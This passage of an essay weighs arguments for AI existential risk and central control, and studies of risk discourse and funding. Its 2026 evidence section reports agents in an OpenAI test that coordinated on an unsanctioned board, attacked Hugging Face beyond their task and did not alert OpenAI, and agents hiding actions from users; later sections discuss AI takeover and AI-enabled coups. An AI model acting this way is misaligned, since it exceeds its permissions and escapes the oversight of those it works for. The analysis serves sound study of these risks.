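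Such mistakes are harmless while people can see and correct them. Proponents worry about a system that is much more capable than the people correcting it. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has money and computers, and if nobody interferes with it or switches it off. It could therefore resist correction without hating anyone. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different goals favour the same intermediate steps.

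The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built an argument on it with six premises, which Thorstad sets out before criticising them:

- By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Building systems with the right goals will be much harder than building flawed ones that look good enough to use.
- Some of the flawed systems will seek power over people.
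- They will end up taking it from humanity altogether.
- That would be an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones held. Their product is about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A critic who finds any one premise very unlikely can bring the total close to zero, but moderate doubts about all six still leave a risk much higher than airline passengers would accept.

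A disaster also has to be permanent to count as existential. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They want separate evidence for every step from the initial failure to the final outcome. People live in such varied places and conditions that even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. Proponents reply that a capable adversary, unlike an earthquake, can foresee and block attempts at recovery. That reply assumes the system has both the ability and the motive to do so, which are the premises critics doubt most.

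Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, makes a more modest claim. He warns of "rogue AIs", systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not anybody intended the harm, but acknowledges that his fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun publicly disagreed. Bengio thinks such disagreement shows great uncertainty, which is reason enough for much more research into the risks when the stakes are this high. He also points out that researchers like him find it hard to accept that their work might do severe harm, and that companies have money at stake. Both pressures would tend to make experts understate the danger.

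The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely set it aside, so even a low probability is enough to demand action. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests a crude upper limit on risk based on commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger estimates the risk at more than 10% within a decade, about a million times higher, though a flight and a decade are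 hardly comparable units.

Price answers two objections. The first is that probabilities of AI catastrophe are guesses. He replies that risk managers usually work with rough expert judgements, and that doing nothing is also a choice that needs justifying. The second is Pascal's mugging, named after an imaginary mugger who demands your wallet by describing a tiny chance of an astronomically large outcome. If tiny chances count, a lurid enough story could justify forbidding anything. Price concedes this for tiny probabilities, but those AI researchers give are far from tiny. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the astronomical numbers of future people that Cremer and Kemp found objectionable.

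The principle is persuasive as a rule for deciding which risks to take seriously, but it doesn't determine which remedy to choose. It also applies to the remedies themselves. If a tyrant took control of a world authority, that too might be a disaster without a second chance, so the bar for worrying about it should be just as low.

### The evidence of 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon on largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 27-hour horizon grew at that rate for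 a year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The models did worse on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for I. J. Good's intelligence explosion because a machine that can write software for a day but can't pick a worthwhile experiment still needs people to direct research on its successor.

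AI is nevertheless speeding that research up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a METR investigation inside Anthropic concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work on research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders have to take the investigators' word for much of the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on that study, calculated that compounding acceleration would produce superintelligence within a year, but called that extrapolation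 naive. One persistent bottleneck, such as poor judgement or a shortage of chips, would be enough to make it wrong.

An incident in July, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, provided evidence about how AI agents behave. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers, and OpenAI had meant to keep the ones in the test isolated from one another. Redwood Research, which investigated with METR, reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

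Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that many of the agents recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment, and that most of those carried on. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes while trying to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder.

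The incident shows that many copies of a system can cooperate against their developer's wishes and that a leading company can fail to contain them, but not that the copies wanted lasting power over people. An agent trying to get a good score has reason to take only as much control as the score requires. In this case, people also found out what had happened, investigated it and published their findings.

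### Objections to the premises

Thorstad agrees that power would be useful to machines with many different goals, but denies that they would therefore take it. He points out that money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the rule of law. Carlsmith's argument depends on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to an extent that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Showing that AI systems will be somewhat misaligned doesn't establish this claim, since a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but gives no reason for fear.

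Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that machines would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose 2021 model Thorstad examines, treat power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. Suppose a system could end up in any of ten states, and being switched off leads to only one of them. If we assign ten different rewards to those states at random, the best reward will be in one of the other nine states 90% of the time, so a system that maximises its reward will usually avoid being switched off. The result holds for randomly assigned rewards, but training does not assign goals at random, and preferring to stay switched on is far less extreme than overthrowing every government. Thorstad concludes that such theorems also fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

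Thorstad also doubts that an advanced system would misunderstand its instructions as badly as the tomato agent did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about this plan, it rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons.

The July incident weakens this reassurance, since most of the agents that understood they were exceeding their task did so anyway. A model's answer to a moral question is poor evidence of what it will do while pursuing a difficult goal. But the incident also partly supports Thorstad's claim that agents with several concerns bend some scruples and keep others. One agent kept using its illicit access but declined to delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks". No one knows whether those scruples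 would hold if agents were more capable and the stakes higher.

Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech rejects the idea of AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Mueller argues that there is no such thing as a general intelligence for a machine to possess, that people project desires and a survival instinct onto things they have built, and that superior calculation would not give a machine unlimited power over physical resources and institutions.

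The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be good at everything, so the attack was possible even if Mueller is right that intelligence isn't a single general quantity. They also didn't need human desires, only a task and a training history that made breaking the rules look useful. The point about physical power is stronger. A program that gets into a company's computers does not automatically control an army or a factory, and it may need people to give it access. Proponents have to explain how it would get that access, and they often answer that people will grant it because AI does the work more cheaply. That answer depends on how employers and governments behave as well as on what AI can do.

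The most direct empirical challenge came from *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, by Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis. He argued that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or intractable lethal misalignment. In his account, experiments with self-improving systems produced small gains and then stalled, and human researchers had devised every major advance in model design. He also noted that research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6.

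A year later, this argument looks much weaker on self-improvement. The fall in MMLU gains was always doubtful evidence, because models have less room to improve as their scores approach 100%. Time horizons have no such ceiling, and they kept growing. METR's findings at Anthropic are also close to what El Louadi said nobody had seen, since AI now seems to be speeding up AI research substantially. People still direct that research, so it is not yet the autonomous loop that Good described.

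Later events have also weakened his claim about strategic awareness, because hundreds of agents coordinated an attack they recognised as outside their task. He is still right that nobody has observed lethal misalignment that engineers could not correct. But it could only be observed in a catastrophe or something close to one, so the lack of such an observation is little reassurance about systems more capable than today's.

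The evidence from 2026 supports the early premises of the case for danger better than the later ones. Powerful AI agents exist, companies have strong reasons to build them, and some of these agents break rules they can state. The step from there to humanity permanently losing control is still an inference about future systems.

### Why proponents turn to central control

Even if the inference is sound, justifying a central authority takes further premises. The most important is that one careless developer can harm everyone, however careful the others are. A restaurant with a dirty kitchen makes its own customers ill, so diners and local inspectors can mostly deal with it. The harm from an uncontrollable AI would not be limited to its developer's customers. If ten developers each ran an independent 2% risk of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about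 18%.

Another premise is that voluntary restraint breaks down under competition. Every company might prefer a world in which all of them slow down, but each loses money and influence if it slows down alone. Several announced pauses in 2026, but a pause that rivals don't join mainly gives those rivals time to catch up. Countries face a similar problem, and they also fear that a rival will use AI for war. On this view, developers need someone who can bind all of them at once, much as fishing fleets need a shared quota to prevent overfishing.

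Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the 2019 paper that contains the "freedom tag". He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons came close, but they require rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make them at home from sand, metal and glass. Banning those materials would have been hopeless, and among the millions of people able to make a weapon, somebody would have wanted to use one.

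Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve problems among states, and people have widely varied motives. He claimed only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident the hypothesis was false. He considered four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger preventive policing, and effective global governance. Other writers would add resilience, making society better able to survive an attack or an accident.

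How many people an authority would need to watch depends on which kind of black ball AI resembles. Watching everybody makes sense only if almost anybody could cause the disaster. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so for now an authority could watch a few dozen data centres and leave everyone else alone. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability tends to fall as methods improve. Controls designed for a few large companies might then fail unless they were extended to thousands of smaller ones.

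Proposals for central control differ in how much they centralise. The mildest is a national licence like the one Anderljung and colleagues considered. A developer would have to show an agency its security and test results before releasing a frontier model, or perhaps before training it, and the agency could refuse permission. Aircraft makers already work under a comparable system. A national agency can build on existing law and answer to a legislature, but it has no power over developers abroad. It may also have to recruit its experts from the companies it regulates, which makes regulatory capture more likely.

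A treaty with verification would extend the limits across borders. States might agree not to train models above a certain amount of computing, to register their advanced chips and to let inspectors check how large data centres are used. Chips are easier to track than ideas, and only a few companies can make the best ones. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection of nuclear sites, which is only partly encouraging because Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the agency was inspecting the sites Iraq had declared. AI inspectors would also have to reassure states that they weren't stealing commercial and military secrets.

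The most centralised design is an international agency that does the dangerous research itself, with a ban on anyone else doing it. Supporters often compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Such an agency would end the race among its members and let researchers take their time, but it would also put the world's most powerful technology in one institution. Bengio proposed a less concentrated version, in which a multilateral network of laboratories in different countries would study safe and defensive AI, so that research on protecting people from rogue systems would not depend on one government or company.

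### When central control is worth its risks

Every one of these designs could reduce the chance of catastrophe, and each could also help somebody seize or abuse power. A simple rule makes the choice clearer. Central control is worth having if

*cut in the chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > added chance of lasting misrule × loss from misrule + ordinary costs.*

Lasting misrule means a tyranny or captured authority that people cannot remove. Ordinary costs include delayed medicines, inspectors' salaries and lost competition. Suppose an existential catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, lasting misrule 50 and the ordinary costs half a unit. The table compares two people who agree on these figures and on a 10% chance of catastrophe without central control.

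| | Optimist about control | Pessimist about control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without central control | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe with central control | 6% | 9% |
| Benefit | 0.04 × 100 = 4 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| Added chance of lasting misrule | 1% | 3% |
| Expected cost of misrule | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 | 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 |
| Ordinary costs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Result | 4 − 1 = 3 in favour | 1 − 2 = 1 against |

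The optimist thinks inspectors would catch most dangerous projects and that courts and voters would restrain the inspectors. The pessimist expects secret projects to continue and officials to keep whatever powers they get. They reach opposite conclusions although they are equally afraid of AI, and greater fear might not make them agree. If both believed the danger was 20%, and the pessimist still expected central control to remove a tenth of it, the benefit would rise to 2 units and only just match the harms. The optimist in the table would change sides only if central control added seven percentage points to the chance of misrule instead of one.

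These numbers are invented, and critics say the same of the numbers in the public debate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a figure when a question is too complicated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure such as Hubinger's sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data support. They are right that nobody has measured these probabilities, but Price's reply is also right, because a government that refuses to estimate them still has to choose a policy. The arithmetic is most useful for showing people where they disagree. In this example, better evidence on whether inspections work would do more to resolve the dispute than another survey of experts' fears.

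The rule also requires comparing central control with its realistic alternative, which is rarely an absence of rules. That alternative might be a mixture of liability law, national regulators and outside testing. If that mixture would already reduce the danger from 10% to 7%, the optimist's central authority would reduce it by only one more percentage point, and its net benefit would be zero.

### Proponents who fear concentrated power

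Several of those who warn of extinction also worry about who ends up in charge, though critics sometimes write as if they did not. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, describe how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse. An AI workforce could replace them and be loyal, perhaps secretly, to a single leader. In a post introducing the report, they compare this with an AI takeover. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, but in a coup it does so for the people who control it. They consider the danger comparable in importance to an AI takeover and much more neglected.

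The pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November post for Forethought's newsletter, estimated a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The writer combined gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs were also gut feelings, and gave wide ranges. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would lower the figure to about 12%, before adding any risk of a seizure of power if either assumption fails.

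Most of the total comes from scenarios involving presidents, prime ministers or dictators. In the two most likely, an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or an elected leader allies with a top AI company. Scenarios involving only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see the threat coming and has the means to stop it. If this is right, regulators are a valuable check on companies, but an alliance between a government and the company it oversees would be more dangerous than either alone. A national project that merged the leading laboratories under a president would create something very similar to that alliance.

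Rivalry among companies provides some protection too. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capability. She expects people to depend increasingly on AI to defend themselves from AI, so a company that got far ahead could gain unprecedented power over everyone else. The race that makes developers careless also keeps any one of them from dominating. A central authority that ended the race would have to replace that check with others. Davidson and colleagues suggest rules for legitimate uses of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and giving several actors the ability to prevent a coup.

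*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, who are trying to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration. It also warns that the concentration would probably reinforce itself, because those in power could use their advantage in AI to stay there. If a tyranny could last for ever, the loss of 50 units assigned to misrule in the calculation may be too low.

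### Catastrophes that accumulate

The argument so far has been about a sudden disaster, which is also what most critics have in mind when they complain that existential risk distracts from present harms. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls such an event decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. Fabricated news erodes trust, surveillance weakens opposition, automation destabilises the economy, and cyberattacks disrupt services. When a crisis comes, citizens no longer believe official warnings and institutions can't coordinate a response.

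On this account, people who worry about biased software and people who worry about extinction may be studying different stages of one process, so their priorities conflict much less than supposed. Central control also looks inadequate if it covers only the largest training runs, because it would miss harms that ordinary models cause in millions of separate uses.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of control that could happen without a crisis. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so ordinary people have some bargaining power even where they have few formal rights. That dependence weakens as AI becomes a cheaper substitute. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies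 that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more.

This could happen without any machine seeking power, so Thorstad's objection to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does not apply. It could also happen if each employer or minister who hands over a task is making a sensible decision. The doubtful premise is that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate work to AI may still keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI and institutions that can change the arrangement. Electorates have redistributed power from landowners and factory owners before, but they did so while the economy depended on voters' labour. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which it would not.

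Their account gives reasons both for and against central control. One danger they describe is a state that no longer needs its citizens, so strengthening the state could make matters worse. Yet they also expect those who resist replacing people to lose out to those who don't, and this kind of competition leads others to propose a world authority. A country that wanted to keep people in its workplaces, army and government might need its rivals to agree to do the same. Such an agreement would be much harder for inspectors to check than a limit on training runs, because it would cover ordinary decisions about whom to employ and whom to obey.

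## Studies of texts, publications and funding: who defines AI risk

Any national or global authority over AI has to start from someone's account of the danger. Critics say this account comes from too narrow a group. Researchers have tried to identify that group by studying manifestos, government documents, academic journals and lists of grants.

### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of three camps is based on Sheila Jasanoff's idea of a sociotechnical imaginary. Jasanoff, who studies how science and politics shape each other, uses the term for a shared vision of a desirable future that people act out in public, build into their institutions and expect science and technology to deliver. For example, the expectation that every family would own a car shaped suburbs before every family had one.

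Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts on four dimensions: *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022).

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly limit AI | Abundance through endless growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
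| Social order | Everyone loses if the machines escape control | Builders and markets lead, and regulators obstruct | Communities share in research and get paid for it |
| Science and technology | Machines may take progress out of human hands | The cure for every material problem | A political activity, in which not building is sometimes right |
| Human agency | A narrow chance to create a global "off switch" | Freedom to build, within a path that markets set | Inequality deepens unless communities resist |

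They called all three texts deterministic, because each writer presents one future as nearly certain unless people adopt that writer's remedy. This stretches the word, since a doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient without treatment is not a fatalist. MIRI may be much too confident about what AI would do without its remedy, but that is an objection to its evidence, not a sign of determinism. The choice of texts probably also affected the result, since manifesto writers usually predict disaster if their advice is ignored. A technical report or a committee submission from the same camp might have sounded less certain.

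On authority, they found that MIRI favours technocratic government and centralised global coordination. The finding on coordination is secure, because MIRI openly asks for it. The finding on technocracy is more of an inference, because by their own account MIRI puts its hope in political will and cooperation among governments, which elected politicians could supply. The three texts show that a leading existential-risk organisation argues from the risk of extinction to central control, and that Andreessen and DAIR do not, but they do not show how many others in each camp would agree.

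Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe a broader 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable, disruptive and necessary for their societies. Once they had invested in AI, they needed returns, so they became more committed to its promise. They were already treating AI as unstoppable before the extinction warnings of 2023. This fits the AI Now Institute's suspicion that the promise of AI has shifted authority at least as much as fear has.

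### How American officials and scientists describe the danger

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied a larger sample of 25 American "speech acts", meaning documents and public statements by people or bodies with the standing to shape opinion. These came from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, CNN and The New York Times. The researchers tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization", then counted the tags and noted which ones occurred together. Following Corry's distinction, they treated frequent talk of adversaries and military responses as a sign of threat language, and talk of regulation and monitoring as a sign of risk language.

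"Militarization" accounted for 10.67% of the tags in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, but only 1.60% in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. "Regulation" accounted for 3.34% of the tags in the commission's report and 20.32% in the order. The commission also referred to China 696 times. The share of tags under "militarization" was higher still, at 43.7%, in a 2020 report from the Congressional Research Service.

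Much of this is unsurprising, because the commission's subject was national security and the research service's report had "national security" in its title. Most of the threat language dates from Donald Trump's first term, so the researchers wondered whether the administration in office also mattered, but they had too few texts to tell.

In this sample, the dates count against the version of the critics' theory in which warnings of extinction pushed American officials towards emergency thinking. The documents most focused on military concerns came years before the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, and Biden's order, which emphasises regulation, came five months after it.

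Scientists mostly wrote on behalf of humanity rather than the nation. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, scientists issued statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice in which they repeatedly called the risks "catastrophic" but asked for international governance rather than emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed the 2023 statement as more extreme, as threat language about humanity, because its signatories spoke of extinction and compared AI with nuclear war. That classification is debatable, because the signatories asked for no extraordinary measures. Aschenbrenner's essay was an exception among the technical texts because it put the nation first.

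The researchers did not find the scientists' "catastrophic" register in the domestic government documents. They describe scientists and politicians as competing for epistemic authority, rather than a small circle already holding it.

They also argue that governments could adopt many of the proposed rules without treating AI as a security matter. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and drug makers already face similar requirements. But they think people would probably have to accept AI as a security issue before a government or world agency could register, monitor and control every AI above some level of capability. If they are right, the critics' worry about securitization applies mainly to the more centralised proposals.

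### What "safety" means in three jurisdictions

An international authority would also need its members to mean the same thing by "safety". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) tests whether the European Union, the United States and China do. It uses a computer to map which words occur near one another in official documents from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

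The program moved through each text in windows of 15 words and looked for pairs that appeared together more often than chance would predict. The measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

*NPMI = ln[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y),*

where p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows containing each word, and p(x, y) is the share containing both. It is 0 for words that meet only by chance and 1 for words that always appear together. Suppose "safety" and "health" each appear in 10% of windows. Chance would bring them together in 1%. If they actually meet in 5%, the score is about 0.54, close to the 0.517 that Guo and Zhang found for this pair in the EU's documents.

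They then analysed the words as a network. They treated a word with many links as a sign of what a government thinks the problem is, and a word linked to other well-connected words as a sign of how the government exercises power.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Word with the best-connected links | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |
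| Words closest to "safety" | Health, security | Robustness, reliability | Stability, testing |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product that needs certification, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of the system that maintains social order. In their view, international coordination fails more because the three regulate different things under the same name than because their values differ.

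The results list the top five words on each measure for each jurisdiction. None of these 45 entries concerns extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and the American lists include privacy, employment, finance and justice. The lists suggest that talk of existential risk has not displaced present harms from official documents, although the study was not designed to test this.

However, counting links can miss what matters in a law. Biden's reporting rule for powerful models is not obvious among the American entries, although it may have mattered more to AI companies than many mentions of education. Some of the contrast with China also comes from language, since *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The researchers also shaped the network by using a dictionary of policy terms and a rule that protected links from words such as "safety". Even if the three governments use "safety"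 differently, their negotiators could still agree on something narrower, such as a limit on the computing power used in training.

### What peer-reviewed papers take for granted

On 27 September 2024, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, and rejected most of the rest as irrelevant or too brief on the subject, which left 81 papers. At least two of the three read each paper to find out how its authors defined AI, how they estimated the danger, and what economic and political conditions they thought the danger depended on.

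The answers were often poor. Many authors compared AI with people as if the two were rivals. A considerable number made loss of control depend on machines becoming conscious or self-aware, without explaining how that would happen. One author expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Two others suggested building humanoid robots as "heirs" in case humans die out. Estimates of the danger were common and varied widely. One philosopher argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while two others thought progress in language-based agents could bring the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI down to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues, like Shendruk, object that such figures make guesses seem authoritative.

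Their most important finding is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, electricity, investment, ownership or politics on which advanced AI depends. Most of the authors were computer scientists and engineers, along with some analytic philosophers. This is fairly direct evidence for the critics' claim about epistemic authority, since people trained in economics or political science might have asked who would pay for such a system and who could stop it.

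However, the sample makes the field look narrower than it is. Bareis and colleagues concede that critics seem to publish outside these two databases, and much of the existential-risk debate takes place in blogs, books and reports, which they deliberately excluded. A search for "rogue AI" would also miss technical papers that describe the same failures under other names. Bareis and colleagues report their results in phrases such as "many papers" and "almost no contribution", so a reader cannot tell whether 20 or 50 of the 81 papers depend on machine consciousness.

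The review concludes that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible outcomes that policymakers should prioritise. This goes further than its evidence, because a danger can be real even when some arguments for it are poor, and the better arguments, such as Carlsmith's, do not require machines to be conscious. The review also covers only work that the databases had indexed by September 2024. It praises Thorstad, one of the few exceptions, for pointing to the physical limits on making ever denser chips. Those limits exist, but they have not yet stopped the growth in the length of tasks that METR finds AI systems can complete.

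### From words to policy

These studies show which words, remedies and people tend to go together, but none shows that a way of talking about AI caused a government to act. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter the policymakers' imaginaries", whether through lobbying, the media or something else, and leave interviews with those involved to other researchers.

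Bareis and colleagues are less careful in their introduction, where they say that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. Oldenburg and Papyshev, however, chose Andreessen to represent the camp that treats such fears as the enemy. These accounts of his influence cannot both be right. A better example in the review is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech in September 2023. She had evidently heard the warning, but the Commission had proposed its AI law more than two years earlier.

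Personnel records come closer to showing influence. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the organisation AlgorithmWatch, point to a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety research. In 2022 the programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They call this a direct channel of influence. The placement certainly gave access, which opponents of existential-risk arguments would also have welcomed, but showing influence would require evidence that a draft, an amendment or a list of witnesses changed because of the fellow.

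Their evidence on careers inside AI companies is weaker. They looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 and saw fewer research openings on AI's effects on society than on speculative dangers. They gave no counts, and one of their examples of work on society, managing OpenAI's environmental and supply-chain responsibilities, is not a research job.

### Who pays for research on AI risk

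Loi and colleagues also write that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to alignment research. Their figure comes from a 2023 forum post, which gives it as the funder's total spending since 2017 on AI safety, a category broader than alignment. This was about 12% of the $2.8 billion the funder had given away by then.

The forum post is also badly out of date. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than the forum post counted for the funder's first several years combined.

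The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest for people seeking grants, covers 11 funders. Its figures, many of them estimates, add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals may count some money twice, and they include $400 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, which is rather higher than the funder's own figure. On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the money in 2025 and is expected to supply more than half in 2026.

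Most of Coefficient Giving's own money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The other large funders include the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Gebru and colleagues complained in 2023 about academics who depend on Silicon Valley money, but the funding they described was much smaller.

Such concentration gives a few people a lot of say over which questions researchers study. To speed up grants, Coefficient Giving now typically requires only one person besides the lead investigator to approve them. It recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. It has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks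 AI's progress. A government seeking a second opinion on AI's dangers could easily find that the same funder had paid for both opinions, though the grants don't make these organisations' findings wrong.

Loi and colleagues suggest that the industry tolerates this research partly because worrying about superintelligence costs a company nothing. They argue that either the AI stays under control and profits continue, or it escapes and profits no longer matter, whereas rules on surveillance or energy use would cost money now. This argument was more persuasive in 2025 than after the training pauses and delayed releases of 2026, when fears about control did slow companies down, though much less than many of their critics want.

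### Whether research on present harms lost out

The essay that weighed five kinds of evidence for the distraction claim in late 2023 included a check of grants. Organisations that study present harms had not found it harder to raise funds after that spring, as would be expected if existential risk were drawing money away. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, after $570,000 over five years in 2021. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Foundations can take a year or more to change direction, however, so the check could rule out only a sudden collapse in funding.

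The essay also modelled Google searches to estimate how those about existential risk were related to those about present harms, after accounting for general interest in AI, which it assumed drives both. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), those for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 and those for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, while those for copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to tell from zero. The essay rightly treats this as weak evidence. Reporters quoted Bender in their stories about the extinction statement, so people may have looked her up without becoming more worried about biased software.

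Some evidence suggested the opposite. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk covered topics related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that they thought other bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

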